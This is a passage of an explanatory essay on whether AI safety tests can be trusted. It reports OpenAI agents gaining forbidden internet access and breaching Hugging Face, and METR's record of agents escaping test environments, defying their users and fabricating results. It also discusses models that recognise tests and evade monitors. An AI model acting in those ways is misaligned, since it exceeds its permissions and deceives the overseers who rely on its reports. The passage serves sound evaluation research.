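OpenAI had some evidence of the danger that didn't come from test scores. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

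The incident wasn't unique. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases in which agents from leading companies did something their users didn't want, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results. We can't calculate a failure rate from that count because nobody knows the total number of uses.

### How well the repairs work

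Defenders of testing can reply that these are faults in particular tests, and that evaluators can build better ones. Evaluators have several ways to do this, but the evidence for them is uneven.

The evidence is strongest for realistic tests. OpenAI reports that when it simulated GPT-5.5's deployment using that model's own past conversations, the simulated rates of forbidden content typically differed from the real rates by a factor of only 1.2. This shows that the simulation closely reproduces behavior already seen in use, but the forecasts for GPT-5.6 may have been less accurate, and changes to the method prevented OpenAI from fairly checking its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. The simulation also regenerates only the last reply in each conversation, so it can't show what a thousand agents would do over several days.

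OpenAI also found that better results on the tests it had built from its long-task model's failures led to safer behaviour in use, though it gave no figures. Such tests should help against failures that resemble past ones, but they can't cover kinds of failure nobody has seen yet.

Hidden tests address the narrower problem that a model may have seen the questions in training. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues wrote new questions to match GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points on the new questions, while the leading models' accuracy fell very little. But secrecy protects a test only while the system can't reach it, and in both METR's evaluation and the Hugging Face incident, agents looked for material they weren't supposed to see. A model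 can also recognise a question as a test without having seen it before.

Monitoring has the advantage of observing real conduct. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it hadn't run them on the evaluations that led to the break-in. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had improved those monitors using knowledge of what the agents did, so the claim is weak evidence about how they would handle a different incident. METR and Redwood's investigation didn't cover how well safeguards worked.

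An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it, as the 27 June alert shows. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered the alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Another approach is to examine or change what happens inside the model. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin and colleagues trained a model to write code in one style when it detected a test and in another style otherwise. When they suppressed the internal activity associated with detecting a test, the model switched to the non-test style, even when the prompt indicated an evaluation.

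This result is promising because the researchers knew what the model would do in ordinary use and could check that the method revealed it. But they had trained the difference into the model themselves, and it involved a harmless habit. With a commercial model, evaluators wouldn't know whether there was any difference to find. Outsiders would also need more access than they usually get. METR similarly says that finding out whether training has merely taught a model to evade its monitors requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

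An imperfect method can still be valuable if it doesn't share the weakness of the ordinary tests. In the earlier calculation, the probability that the model behaves well everywhere stopped at 83%, and no number of further tests that the model recognises could raise it. Suppose an internal examination detects half of the models that misbehave only when they don't recognise a test, and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability rises to 0.50 / 0.55, or about 91%.
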